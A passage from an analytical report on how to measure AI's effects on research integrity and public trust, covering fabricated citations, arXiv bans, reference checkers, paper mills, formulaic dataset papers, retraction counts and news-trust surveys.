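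Fabricated references are also more common where authors seem to use LLMs more. Zhao and colleagues estimated LLM use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts, and found that these estimates had a correlation of 0.441 with the rate of fabricated references. Differences in estimated LLM use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references.

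Inexperience could explain part of this relationship. Senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers without them. Newcomers may both use LLMs more and check references less. But carelessness alone does not explain references to nonexistent works well. Before ChatGPT, careless authors mostly misspelled names or gave the wrong year, while LLMs readily produce a complete reference to an article that never existed. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews and fabricated nearly 20% of their 176 references.

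If a fifth of chatbot references are fake, as in that experiment, authors would need to take only about 1.4% of their references from a chatbot unchecked to reach Zhao's 0.27% for PubMed Central. For every fake reference, there would be four real ones that no one had chosen by reading the literature. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of such references, since even the real references in papers with fabrications leaned towards authors who were already prolific and highly cited.

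Topaz and colleagues name paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as other contributing causes. They found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Authors can also copy a fabricated reference without using AI. For example, Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent conference paper listed in Google Scholar. A fabricated reference therefore doesn't prove that the paper's author used an LLM, but LLM use fits the timing, the differences between fields and the form of the fabricated references better than any other proposed cause.

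### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

*GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 76.7% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references. The NeurIPS papers with fabricated references had each passed three to five reviewers.

Zhao and colleagues compared the papers that arXiv accepted with 30,981 that its moderators rejected. By August 2025, fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected papers, but 78.8% of all fabricated references were in accepted papers. These figures imply that the rejected papers contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the fabricated ones, which is a decent result given that the moderators weren't auditing reference lists.

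The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The comparison leaves out any preprints that editors rejected because of their references, so it doesn't show that journals miss 85% of all the fabricated references they receive.

Rejections seem to be common. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. One political economy journal rejected a quarter of its roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. Editors may therefore be stopping many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correcting the references in those they accept. Rejected authors can try another journal.

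Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the 2,810 papers that Topaz flagged, according to Retraction Watch. Some delay is expected because retractions usually take years, and about three quarters of the flagged papers dated from 2025 or later, assuming the archive grew at a steady pace. Publishers also may not have known about the fake references.

Researchers also disagree about the right response. Two former editors of medical journals argued in *The Lancet* that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz favours retraction when the fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions, and a correction when one or two are incidental. About 91% of the flagged papers had only one or two, but in one cancer journal article, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. CIDRAP reports that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles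 than in other papers. They may do more damage in reviews, which readers use as summaries of the evidence.

### arXiv's penalties

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes the examples, which include fabricated references and a chatbot's leftover comments to its user. Nature reports that authors can appeal, and that after the ban arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. arXiv's scientific director described a somewhat softer version to CERN Courier (2026), in which only some authors must get peer review first and the requirement typically ends after three papers.

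Before the ban, arXiv stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. The October limit on submissions, which Gault (2026) puts at two papers per author per month, came after the ban.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Zhao's estimate of 3,353 fabricated references in August 2025 supports their doubt. If each affected paper had one or two, arXiv would have had to find and act on between 1,700 and 3,400 papers that month. Staff would also have had to confirm each case, because a statistical excess doesn't show which authors submitted fabricated references.

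Even weak enforcement could change the indicator, since authors who fear a ban have a reason to check that their references exist. A fall in fabricated references on arXiv after May 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that LLMs had improved. Comparing arXiv with bioRxiv before and after that date would help separate the two explanations, as long as bioRxiv didn't introduce similar penalties. Better models should reduce fabrications on both servers, while the ban should mainly affect arXiv.

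### The limits of automatic checkers

Software that checks references could remove many fakes before publication, but current tools raise too many false alarms to use without human review. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had other serious problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the bad ones. At HalluCiteChecker's false-alarm rate, an editor would have to clear about 14 references in a paper with 50 good ones. The test used only three documents, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

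Results from ICLR, another major AI conference, are more encouraging. GPTZero's software scanned more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000 of them, or 1.3%, for manual checks. But if 0.39% of the references were fabricated, as Zhao estimates for arXiv, at most three in ten flags were correct.

Partly real references are especially hard to catch. Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's audit combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine also included the real work's arXiv number, so a tool that checks only whether the number works would accept them. An automated comparison of author names caught only two of the nine.

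Fake references can also corrupt the databases that checkers rely on. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their own method accepts any title that several papers cite, including a fake one. Auditors could avoid this by requiring a record of the work from its publisher or an official registry.

### Whether the signal will last

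Fabricated references were still increasing in the latest data. Zhao found no sign of a plateau by August 2025, and the rate Topaz measured rose from 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. That 11% increase is smaller than the average quarterly increase of about 30% since 2023, but seven weeks of data are too few to show a lasting slowdown.

The technology to prevent most fabricated references already exists. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that dedicated academic search tools retrieve real papers first, then use ordinary code to check that every citation in the answer matches one of them. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found some wrong details but no invented works. With a sample of that size, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below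 the rates in experiments with chatbots. If authors switch to these tools, or chatbots adopt the same checks, fabricated references could become rare within a few years.

Authors could still cite papers they haven't read. An AI tool can retrieve a real paper and misstate its findings, or an author can write a claim first and then ask the tool for a paper to cite. In both cases the cited paper exists, so checking that it exists won't reveal the problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

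A decline in fabricated references would be good news only if the remaining references supported the claims they accompany. Measuring fabricated references in both submissions and published papers would show whether authors had stopped producing them or editors had started removing them. Publishers and conferences would have to share their submission data, since they hold most of it.

The better long-term indicator is the share of citations that don't support the claims they are cited for. Misused citations were around long before ChatGPT, so this measure needs a baseline. Researchers can still build one from papers published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They would have to check old and new papers the same way and compare similar fields and types of article. If 10% of citations failed to support their claims before ChatGPT, researchers would need to check about 3,800 citations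 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%.

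## Counts of suspected fraud and mass-produced papers

A paper that cites only real works can still contain invented data or report a pattern that arose by chance. Researchers count such papers by looking for images and phrases shared by several papers, text that resembles known fakes, and sudden growth in papers on one dataset. Suspected fraud was growing very fast before ChatGPT existed, so its growth alone is not evidence that AI had an effect. Papers that apply a template to public health data are better evidence because their number rose far above trend after 2022, but AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

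### Fraud, mass production and honest work

A fraudulent paper contains invented data or lists authors who paid to be included. A mass-produced paper may use real data and break no rule, but it follows a template and adds little. Honest researchers also use LLMs to write code or polish their English, and can produce good papers that would otherwise have taken much longer. Each of the usual measures counts a different mix of these three kinds of paper.

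| Measure | Fraud | Low-quality mass production | Honest AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert lists of suspected paper-mill products | Catches mills that reuse images or text | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it |
| Software that looks for text like that of known fakes | Catches mills that use familiar templates | Catches some | Wrongly flags some |
| Papers on a dataset above the forecast number | Counts it | Counts it | Counts it |
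| Retractions | Catches a minority, years later | Rarely catches it | Catches only serious errors |

### Paper-mill growth before ChatGPT

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues combined dozens of expert lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. The experts had mostly looked for unexpected similarities between papers, such as the same image presented as the result of different experiments. Some of the papers contain "tortured phrases", the odd substitutes for standard scientific terms that paraphrasing software produces.

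The number of papers suspected of coming from paper mills doubled every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years (about 5% a year). The number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years, and the number with critical comments on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published work, doubled every 3.6 years.

The 1.5-year figure comes from papers published between 2016 and 2020, according to *Scientific Fraud Has Become an Industry* (O'Grady, 2025), so all of that growth happened before ChatGPT's release. The paper's chart extends the line to 2030, but the later part is an extrapolation.

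Paper-mill output was doubling every 1.5 years before chatbots, and at that rate it would have risen tenfold between 2020 and 2025 without them. To show an AI effect, researchers would need evidence that output had started to double faster, or had kept growing when it would otherwise have slowed.

The expert lists can't yet provide that evidence, because fakes take years to find. Richardson and colleagues also mapped 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, using PubPeer comments from before February 2024. Papers from 2020 made up 20.6% of the total, papers from 2021 made up 6.4%, and papers from 2022 or later made up 2.3%. The drop of more than two thirds from 2020 to 2021 probably occurred because critics hadn't yet examined the newer papers, not because this kind of fraud declined.

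The measured growth before 2020 is also uncertain. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) acknowledges that the lists are biased across fields and over time, and that experts have no standard definition of a paper mill. If volunteers searched harder for recent fakes than for old ones, the true growth was slower than measured. The total is even less certain. The New York Times (2025) reports that Richardson's team thinks the real number of paper-mill products may be 100 times the number it identified, which would be more than three million.

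Before ChatGPT, paper mills had already found ways to get their papers into journals, which a chatbot can't do for them. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at PLOS ONE who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. They also tracked an Indian company that offers guaranteed publication. Its website listed 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, and the company replaced journals that were dropped from major indexes. Lower writing costs help such businesses most if they already have compliant editors.

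### Screening cancer papers for familiar templates

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (BMJ, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues extended the search to papers that nobody had reported. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers. Half came from a set of 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as suspected paper-mill products, and the other half were presumably genuine. The model then screened 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%.

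In two tests, the model caught 87% of the paper-mill papers and correctly passed 96% and 99% of the genuine ones. Scancar and colleagues use the 96% rate to calculate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flags are false. At 99%, only about 9% would be false. The correction for detector errors used earlier for web pages puts the true share of paper-mill papers at about 7% with the 96% rate and 10% with the 99% rate.

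The flags on old papers support the higher figure. The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, years before the first reports of paper mills. If its specificity were 96%, it would have flagged at least 4%. However, topics and writing styles have changed since then, so the model may make more mistakes on recent papers.

The model may also make more mistakes on papers from China, where it flagged 36% of cancer papers. The genuine papers in the tests came mainly from Nordic countries and four leading journals, so the tests give little evidence of how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers. Almost all the fakes in the tests were probably Chinese, since 47% of all the test papers came from China and only half of the total were fake. It is therefore weak evidence against bias that 90% of the fakes the model missed were Chinese, though Scancar and colleagues find this somewhat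 reassuring. Still, bias could explain the whole 36% only if it were extreme, with the model flagging more than a third of genuine Chinese papers.

The number of flagged papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022, when it peaked, and then declined slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the decline:

- Publishers and researchers may have started to stop more fakes.
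- Paper mills may have switched to new templates after the arrival of LLMs.
- PubMed, the index they used, may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

The second possibility would be a serious problem for the indicator, because the count could fall while fraud increased. The model was trained on papers that journals had already caught, mostly from 2013 to 2023, so it would miss papers from mills that now use a chatbot to write each abstract from scratch. Missing records are easier to check for, because they should lower the number of flagged papers without lowering their share of the total.

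### Formulaic papers from a US health survey

Some mass-produced papers use only real data. One source is the US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which publishes data from interviews, examinations and laboratory tests of thousands of people. Free software can download the data and load them directly into an analysis. An author can then test whether one possible influence, such as vitamin D, is linked to one condition, such as depression.

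Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this type from the decade up to October 9, 2024. The average was about four a year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 up to that date. The number for 2021 alone can be calculated from their other figures.

| Year | Formulaic NHANES papers | Multiple of the previous figure |
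|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 3.6 a year | |
| 2021 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 2022 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 82 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 190 by October 9, or about 246 at a full-year rate | 3.0 |

The number was already tripling each year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it grew no faster afterwards, so ChatGPT can't have started the rise. It may have helped sustain the growth, because few things triple every year for long, but these figures can't show whether it did. The early numbers are so small that a handful of papers would change the growth rates.

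The papers' place of origin changed at the same time. Two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Suchak and colleagues suggest that different incentives in China may be responsible, or that a few small groups may have been producing papers in bulk.

These papers can mislead even though their data are real. If researchers test 100 factors that have no link to depression, about five will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor and applied a standard correction for multiple tests. Only 13 of the links remained significant. The correction is strict, but it doesn't account for unpublished tests that found nothing.

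Many authors also used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten left out available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had diabetes data for 1999 to 2020. This pattern could come from trying several periods and reporting only the one that showed a link, or from carelessness.

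### Nine datasets above the forecast

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across 36 health and biomedical datasets. For each dataset, they searched OpenAlex, a large open index of research, for articles from 2014 to 2025 that named it in the title or abstract. They then used the counts up to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025 using ARIMA, which predicts each year's count from recent counts, the changes between them and past forecasting errors.

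Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history for a forecast. Of the other 31, nine had more papers in 2025 than the upper limit of the forecast's 95% interval. If the forecasts were sound, only about one of the 31 would exceed that limit by chance, although nine annual figures are not much to base a forecast on.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 | Year of break, where given | Title word that grew most (share of titles, 2022 and 2025) |
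|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health records, including deaths | 17.4 | 2025 | "trends" (20%, 69%) |
| TriNetX | Patient records, for licensed users | 8.0 | 2025 | "trinetx" (4%, 22%) |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects to the US regulator | 5.6 | 2024 | "faers" (26%, 55%) |
| FinnGen | Genes and health in Finland | 5.5 | 2023 | "causal" (17%, 31%) |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2 | 2023 | "analysis" (21%, 42%) |
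| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 | | "charls" (9%, 29%) |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 | 2023 | "nhanes" (22%, 43%) |
| UK Biobank | Genes and health in the UK | 2.3 | | "risk" (29%, 33%) |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3 | | "mimic-iv" (8%, 29%) |

Together, the nine datasets had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, which leaves an excess of 11,577. As a control, Spick and colleagues searched for "genomics", a mature field that has already tightened its standards against false discoveries. The number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold over the same period. If the nine datasets had grown at that rate, they would have had about 10,700 papers in 2025 and the excess would be about 12,300, which is similar to the estimate from the forecast.

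The excess of 11,577 papers is large for these datasets, but it is fewer than two in every thousand of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025. It also leaves out any declines in papers using other datasets. The number of papers naming the Cancer Genome Atlas fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025, and if researchers simply switched from it to other data, the net increase was smaller.

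Changes in title wording suggest that papers using most of the nine datasets follow templates. The share of titles containing "trends" rose by 49 percentage points among CDC WONDER papers, while no word's share changed by more than 2.5 points among genomics papers. UK Biobank is the exception, with no word gaining more than about four points. The word with the second-largest gain there was "plasma", which may reflect interest in new blood data. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that UK Biobank's regular releases of new data could be a good reason for the growth in papers using it.

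The counts may overstate growth because authors now name the dataset in the title much more often than they did in 2022. If some earlier papers named it only in the body, the search missed them, and part of the measured growth reflects this change in titles. Searching full texts would remove this problem.

Papers with a last-named author in China rose from 27% to 45% of all papers using the nine datasets. Their annual number grew 4.2-fold, an increase of 8,679, while the number from the rest of the world grew 1.9-fold. The US produced 2,408 more papers a year than in 2022, nearly half of them using TriNetX, and Pakistan produced 708 more, mostly using CDC WONDER.

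Spick and colleagues point out that a count of excess papers can't distinguish paper mills from individuals who use LLMs to write formulaic papers. The count also includes honest work done faster with AI. The researchers reviewed trends and titles, not the quality of each paper, so 11,577 isn't a count of bad papers.

### Why the breaks came in different years

The timing of the breaks is weak evidence that AI caused them. All of them came after ChatGPT's release, but Spick and colleagues used every year up to 2022 to set the trend, so their method couldn't have found an earlier break. The formulaic NHANES papers were already multiplying in 2021, but they were too few to affect the total, which was 4,926 papers in 2023 according to PubMed.

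Breaks in 2024 and 2025 are still compatible with an AI effect, because it takes time for someone to notice that a dataset is easy to use, work out a template and pass it on. LLMs also became much better at writing code and analysing data between 2023 and 2025, so they may have made harder datasets usable.

Under that second explanation, the easiest datasets would break from their trends first, but CDC WONDER was among the last to do so, even though it has been online since 1995 and its papers need only simple methods. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 of these papers. All 40 used the same statistical method and software, divided the data in the same way, and had almost identical limitations sections, despite having different authors.

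ChatGPT reached everyone with access to it at the same time, but use of the datasets rose sharply in different years, and 22 of the 31 never exceeded their forecasts. Growth was concentrated in China for seven datasets, in Pakistan for CDC WONDER and in the US for TriNetX. ChatGPT wasn't officially available in China, although authors there could use Chinese models or get round the restrictions. This pattern looks more like recipes for papers spreading through separate networks of authors than like a new tool affecting everyone at once. AI probably made each recipe faster to follow, which would explain why so many networks could expand at the same time.

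Researchers could test this by running an AI-text detector on papers from each dataset before and after its break. If AI drives the growth, papers that follow the template should contain much more AI text than other papers from the same year. Even if they do, their authors might still have produced many of them without AI, but more slowly.

### Open data, incentives and fees

**Open data.** Spick and colleagues argue that papers are easy to mass-produce from free data that software can fetch automatically through a programming interface. Eight of the nine datasets have some open elements. Papers on the Cancer Genome Atlas and the protein database PRIDE declined, even though both have such interfaces. Papers on CHARLS and MIMIC more than doubled, although neither has a public interface and both require people to apply for access or obtain credentials. Easy access probably helps mass production,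 but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Many doctors and researchers need publications for a job or promotion. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2022–2023 survey in which 46.7% of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, writing them for others, or letting others write theirs. Maupin and colleagues suspect that much of the demand for CDC WONDER papers comes from junior doctors who want a US residency or a visa. The average number of authors on these papers rose from two to eight, which gives more people credit for each simple analysis. This pressure to publish is older than ChatGPT and can't explain a sudden change by itself, but it helps to explain who first adopts a template that makes papers easy to produce.

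Open-access publishers that charge authors for each paper earn more when they accept more. Frontiers published 22% of the formulaic NHANES papers and the BMC journals 18%. But two thirds of the CDC WONDER papers since 2023 appeared in journals from Lippincott and Elsevier, some of them as conference abstracts, where a registration fee often guarantees acceptance. None of these studies compares journals that charge authors with journals that don't, so the size of the effect of these fees is unknown.

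Better detection, through new screening tools and more volunteers, can raise the number of suspected paper-mill products and retractions even if fraud hasn't increased. It can't explain the growth in NHANES or CDC WONDER papers, because those counts include every matching paper, whether or not anyone has found fault with it. Dataset counts are therefore a better basis for a trend than lists of suspected fakes, though they are worse at identifying fraud.

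### Why retraction counts lag and jump

Retractions are the most familiar measure of bad science, but they come too late to be much use as an early warning. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. Journals can be somewhat quicker to retract papers from paper mills. Among 204 such retractions in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, the median publication year was 2019 and the median retraction year was 2021. At either speed, it will be 2027 or later before journals retract most of the bad papers published in 2025.

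Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill products that Richardson and colleagues could match to OpenAlex. They expect that only about a quarter of all such papers will ever be retracted. Formulaic papers based on real data are even less likely to be retracted, since a weak or redundant finding isn't usually grounds for it.

The annual totals also depend on when publishers decide to retract suspect papers. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counted over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025. One publisher, Hindawi, accounted for more than 8,000 of the articles retracted in 2023, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. Scancar and colleagues put Hindawi's total at nearly 11,000 over two years. If the remaining 3,000 or so all came in 2024, retractions by other publishers rose from about 6,000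 in 2023 to about 7,000 in 2024, even though the overall total fell.

A single journal can also shift the total. In April 2025, Sage retracted nearly 700 articles from one journal. Richardson and colleagues found that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten from the same journal on the same day. A batch usually reflects one investigation, so counting investigations as well as articles would give a steadier series.

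Grouping retractions by the year the paper appeared can also mislead, by making fraud seem to have peaked just as ChatGPT arrived. Zhou and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 12,000 papers from 2022, more than from any other year, and far fewer from later years. They warn that the recent figures are incomplete because investigations take time. Comparing papers at the same age would be fairer, for example by counting how many from each year journals had retracted within 24 months, but clean-ups in which journals retract many papers at once would still distort the result.

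### Publishers' limits on dataset papers

Some publishers now restrict dataset papers before review. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES, a US health survey. Authors must add other evidence, such as their own data or supporting experiments. The rejection rate for such papers at PLOS ONE rose from 40% to 94%.

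With the same number of submissions, that change would cut the journal's output of these papers by 90%. An outside researcher would see the number of published papers collapse and might think the problem had gone away. The journal's editors would still receive every manuscript, although they could reject most of them quickly. Authors could also send the same papers elsewhere. The formulaic NHANES papers had appeared in 147 journals, and 78% of the papers were in journals that don't belong to Frontiers.

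Authors can also change datasets. Maupin and colleagues suggest that restrictions on other open data may have pushed paper mills towards CDC WONDER, which would help explain why papers using it rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. They think the same pressure could reduce CDC WONDER papers in 2026. Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign up to the end of 2025 that authors were abandoning one dataset for another, but many of the restrictions were only months old by then.

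A preprint server can end a data series more abruptly by closing. In October 2025, the general-purpose server on OSF Preprints announced that it would suspend operations indefinitely, citing the growing volume of AI-generated content and paper-mill activity as one reason. A count of its submissions would then fall to zero, partly because of the problem the count was meant to track.

Ide and Nakayama also warn that strict rules can keep out good exploratory work, and that editors can mistake inexperience for fraud. They point to Japanese surveys that share data only with approved collaborators. Spick and colleagues also favour controlled access, along with requiring researchers to register their analyses in advance. Both measures would create a record of planned analyses, which the present counts lack. Researchers could compare that record with the published papers to see how many tests lay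 behind each reported link.

Without such records, the best way to track mass production is to count papers across a wide panel of datasets and add new datasets as they become popular. A fall in NHANES papers would suggest a real decline only if the panel's total also fell. If publishers released monthly counts of submissions and rejections for each dataset, the signal would come earlier and be harder to distort. Those counts would keep rising if authors were still submitting manuscripts that no longer get published.

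## Trust surveys and experiments on trust

Surveys can measure whether people have stopped believing good sources, which records of visits, edits and papers can't show. Americans' trust in the news fell by about ten points from 2018 to 2022 and was about the same in 2026 as in 2022. In experiments, AI fakes, AI labels and warnings about AI each lowered trust a little. But in an experiment at a German newspaper, an exercise that lowered readers' trust also led them to visit the newspaper's website slightly more.

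### Trust in the news before and after ChatGPT

Gallup first asked Americans about trust in the media in 1972. Its question asks how much trust and confidence people have in mass media "such as newspapers, TV and radio" to report the news fully, accurately and fairly (quoted in Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*). It doesn't mention websites. According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025), between 68% and 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the 1970s, 53% in 1997 and 44% in 2004. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* reports that the figure first reached 32% in 2016. Most of the decline happened before anyone could use a chatbot to write an article.

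Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) covers a shorter period but separates national news, local news and social media. It counts people who have "a lot of" or "some" trust in the information they get from each. The table compares the four years before ChatGPT with the four years after.

| US adults who trust | 2018 | 2022 | September 2026 | Change 2018–2022 | Change 2022–2026 |
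|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media (Gallup) | 45% | 34% | 33% | −11 | −1 |
| National news organizations (Pew) | 71% | 61% | 62% | −10 | +1 |
| Local news organizations (Pew) | 82% | 71% | 75% | −11 | +4 |
| Social media sites (Pew) | 33% | 33% | 38% | 0 | +5 |

The earlier fall in Gallup's series looks steep when measured from 2018 because trust was unusually high that year. From 2016 to 2022, Gallup's figure rose by two points while Pew's figure for national news fell by 15. Neither series shows a faster decline after ChatGPT's release.

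Trust in news has changed differently across countries. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, an annual online survey, asks people whether they think they can trust most news most of the time. The average share who agreed across countries was 44% in 2021, during the pandemic, 42% in 2022, and 40% in each of the next three years. Between 2022 and 2025, the figure fell from 50% to 45% in Germany, rose from 26% to 30% in the US, and edged up from 34% to 35% in the UK, where it had already dropped from 51% in 2015. People in all three countries gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so AI alone can't easily explain why trust moved in different directions.

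The Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, shows little change in trust in the media, which averaged 50% across 28 countries in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Edelman asks whether people trust the media to do what is right, so the figure reflects opinions about conduct as well as accuracy.

Americans' confidence in scientists fell mainly around the pandemic. In April 2020, 87% told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. That share fell to 73% by October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. Fabricated references in scientific papers were increasing fastest while confidence was recovering. Few people read reference lists, so public confidence is unlikely to fall in response until a scandal reaches the news.

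### Politics, wording and healthy distrust

Political events can produce much larger changes in trust than any that researchers have attributed to AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who trusted national news organizations fell from 64% to 35% between July 2019 and June 2021, a period that included the pandemic and a disputed presidential election. Among Democrats, it fell from 86% to 78%.

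The latest rise is also mostly political. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust in the media, as measured by Gallup, rose from a record low of 28% in September 2025 to 33% a year later. Republicans' trust rose from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' fell from 51% to 50%. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, their change alone accounts for about four of the five points. An increase in AI-generated text is unlikely to have raised Republicans' trust while leaving Democrats' almost unchanged.

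Small changes can also be noise. Gallup's 2025 poll had a margin of error of four points. If the 2026 poll had the same margin, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between them. A real rise is more likely given Pew's larger survey, which found that trust in national news rose six points over the same year, with gains in both parties.

The wording of a question matters even more. In September 2026, Gallup found that 33% of Americans trusted the mass media, while Pew found that 62% trusted national news organizations. Pew's "some trust" is an easier standard to meet than Gallup's "fair amount", and "mass media" may make people think of different outlets than "national news organizations" does. Combining the two series would give the false impression of a large change in trust.

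Surveys taken at different times can even show trust moving in opposite directions. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) asked Americans in May about 48 news outlets and calculated net trust, the share who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Average net trust fell from +9 in 2025 to +6. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise Pew found, because Pew's own series shows a rise or a fall depending on the starting month. Trust in national news in that series was 67% in March 2025, 56% that September and 62% in September 2026. YouGov also changes its list of outlets slightly each year.

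Such swings can happen too quickly to have a gradual cause. Pew Research Center also found that the share of Americans with confidence in journalists fell from 47% in October 2025 to 43% in December. A researcher who surveyed people just before and after the launch of a new AI model could mistake a similar drop for an effect of the model.

Researchers also can't tell healthy distrust from damage by looking only at average trust. Suppose 60% of people trust a country's reliable outlets and 40% trust its unreliable ones. Five years later, the figures are 55% and 30%. Average trust has fallen from 50% to 42.5%, but people have become better at telling the two kinds of outlet apart, because the gap in trust has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points.

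### The gap between reliable and unreliable sources

A better measure is the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable sources. In the example, it widens from 20 to 25 points. If AI made people cynical about everything, or made poor sources look professional, the gap should shrink. Researchers would need to choose the sources in advance, using independent checks of accuracy. Otherwise they could end up measuring whether the public shares their own preferences in news sources.

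Pew's figures allow a rough version, with national news organizations as the more reliable group and social media sites as the less reliable one. The division is crude because some national outlets are careless and people also read good newspapers through social media.

| US adults who trust | Feb. 2016 | Aug. 2022 | Sept. 2024 | March 2025 | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
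| National news organizations | 76% | 61% | 59% | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Social media sites | 34% | 33% | 37% | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Gap in points | 42 | 28 | 22 | 26 | 19 | 24 |

The gap narrowed by about two points a year between 2016 and 2022, and has narrowed by about one point a year since. This looks like a long decline that began well before generative AI and may have slowed. Chance could account for much of the recent change. With about 5,000 people in each survey, the gap can easily move by three points between surveys even if nobody's opinion has changed.

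YouGov's data, like Pew's, show the gap widening over the past year. Average net trust in news outlets fell by three points, while average net trust in news on social media platforms fell by seven, from −8 to −15. The difference between the two averages grew from 17 to 21 points.

The gap between trust in national news and trust in social media also helps when a change in the survey shifts every answer. In Pew's series, trust fell between July and November 2019 by 10 points for national news, 6 for local news and 13 for social media. Such a sudden fall in all three may have come from the survey itself, since Pew notes that its wording has changed over time. The gap changed much less, from 36 to 39 points.

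National averages can hide groups in which the gap between trust in national news and trust in social media has nearly closed. Among Americans under 30, 60% trust national news and 52% trust social media, a gap of eight points. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures are 70% and 25%, a gap of 45 points. Since August 2022, the gap has narrowed from 39 to 33 points among Democrats and from 15 to 13 among Republicans. Among Republicans, it was only three points in September 2024, when 40% trusted national news and 37% trusted social media.

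### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

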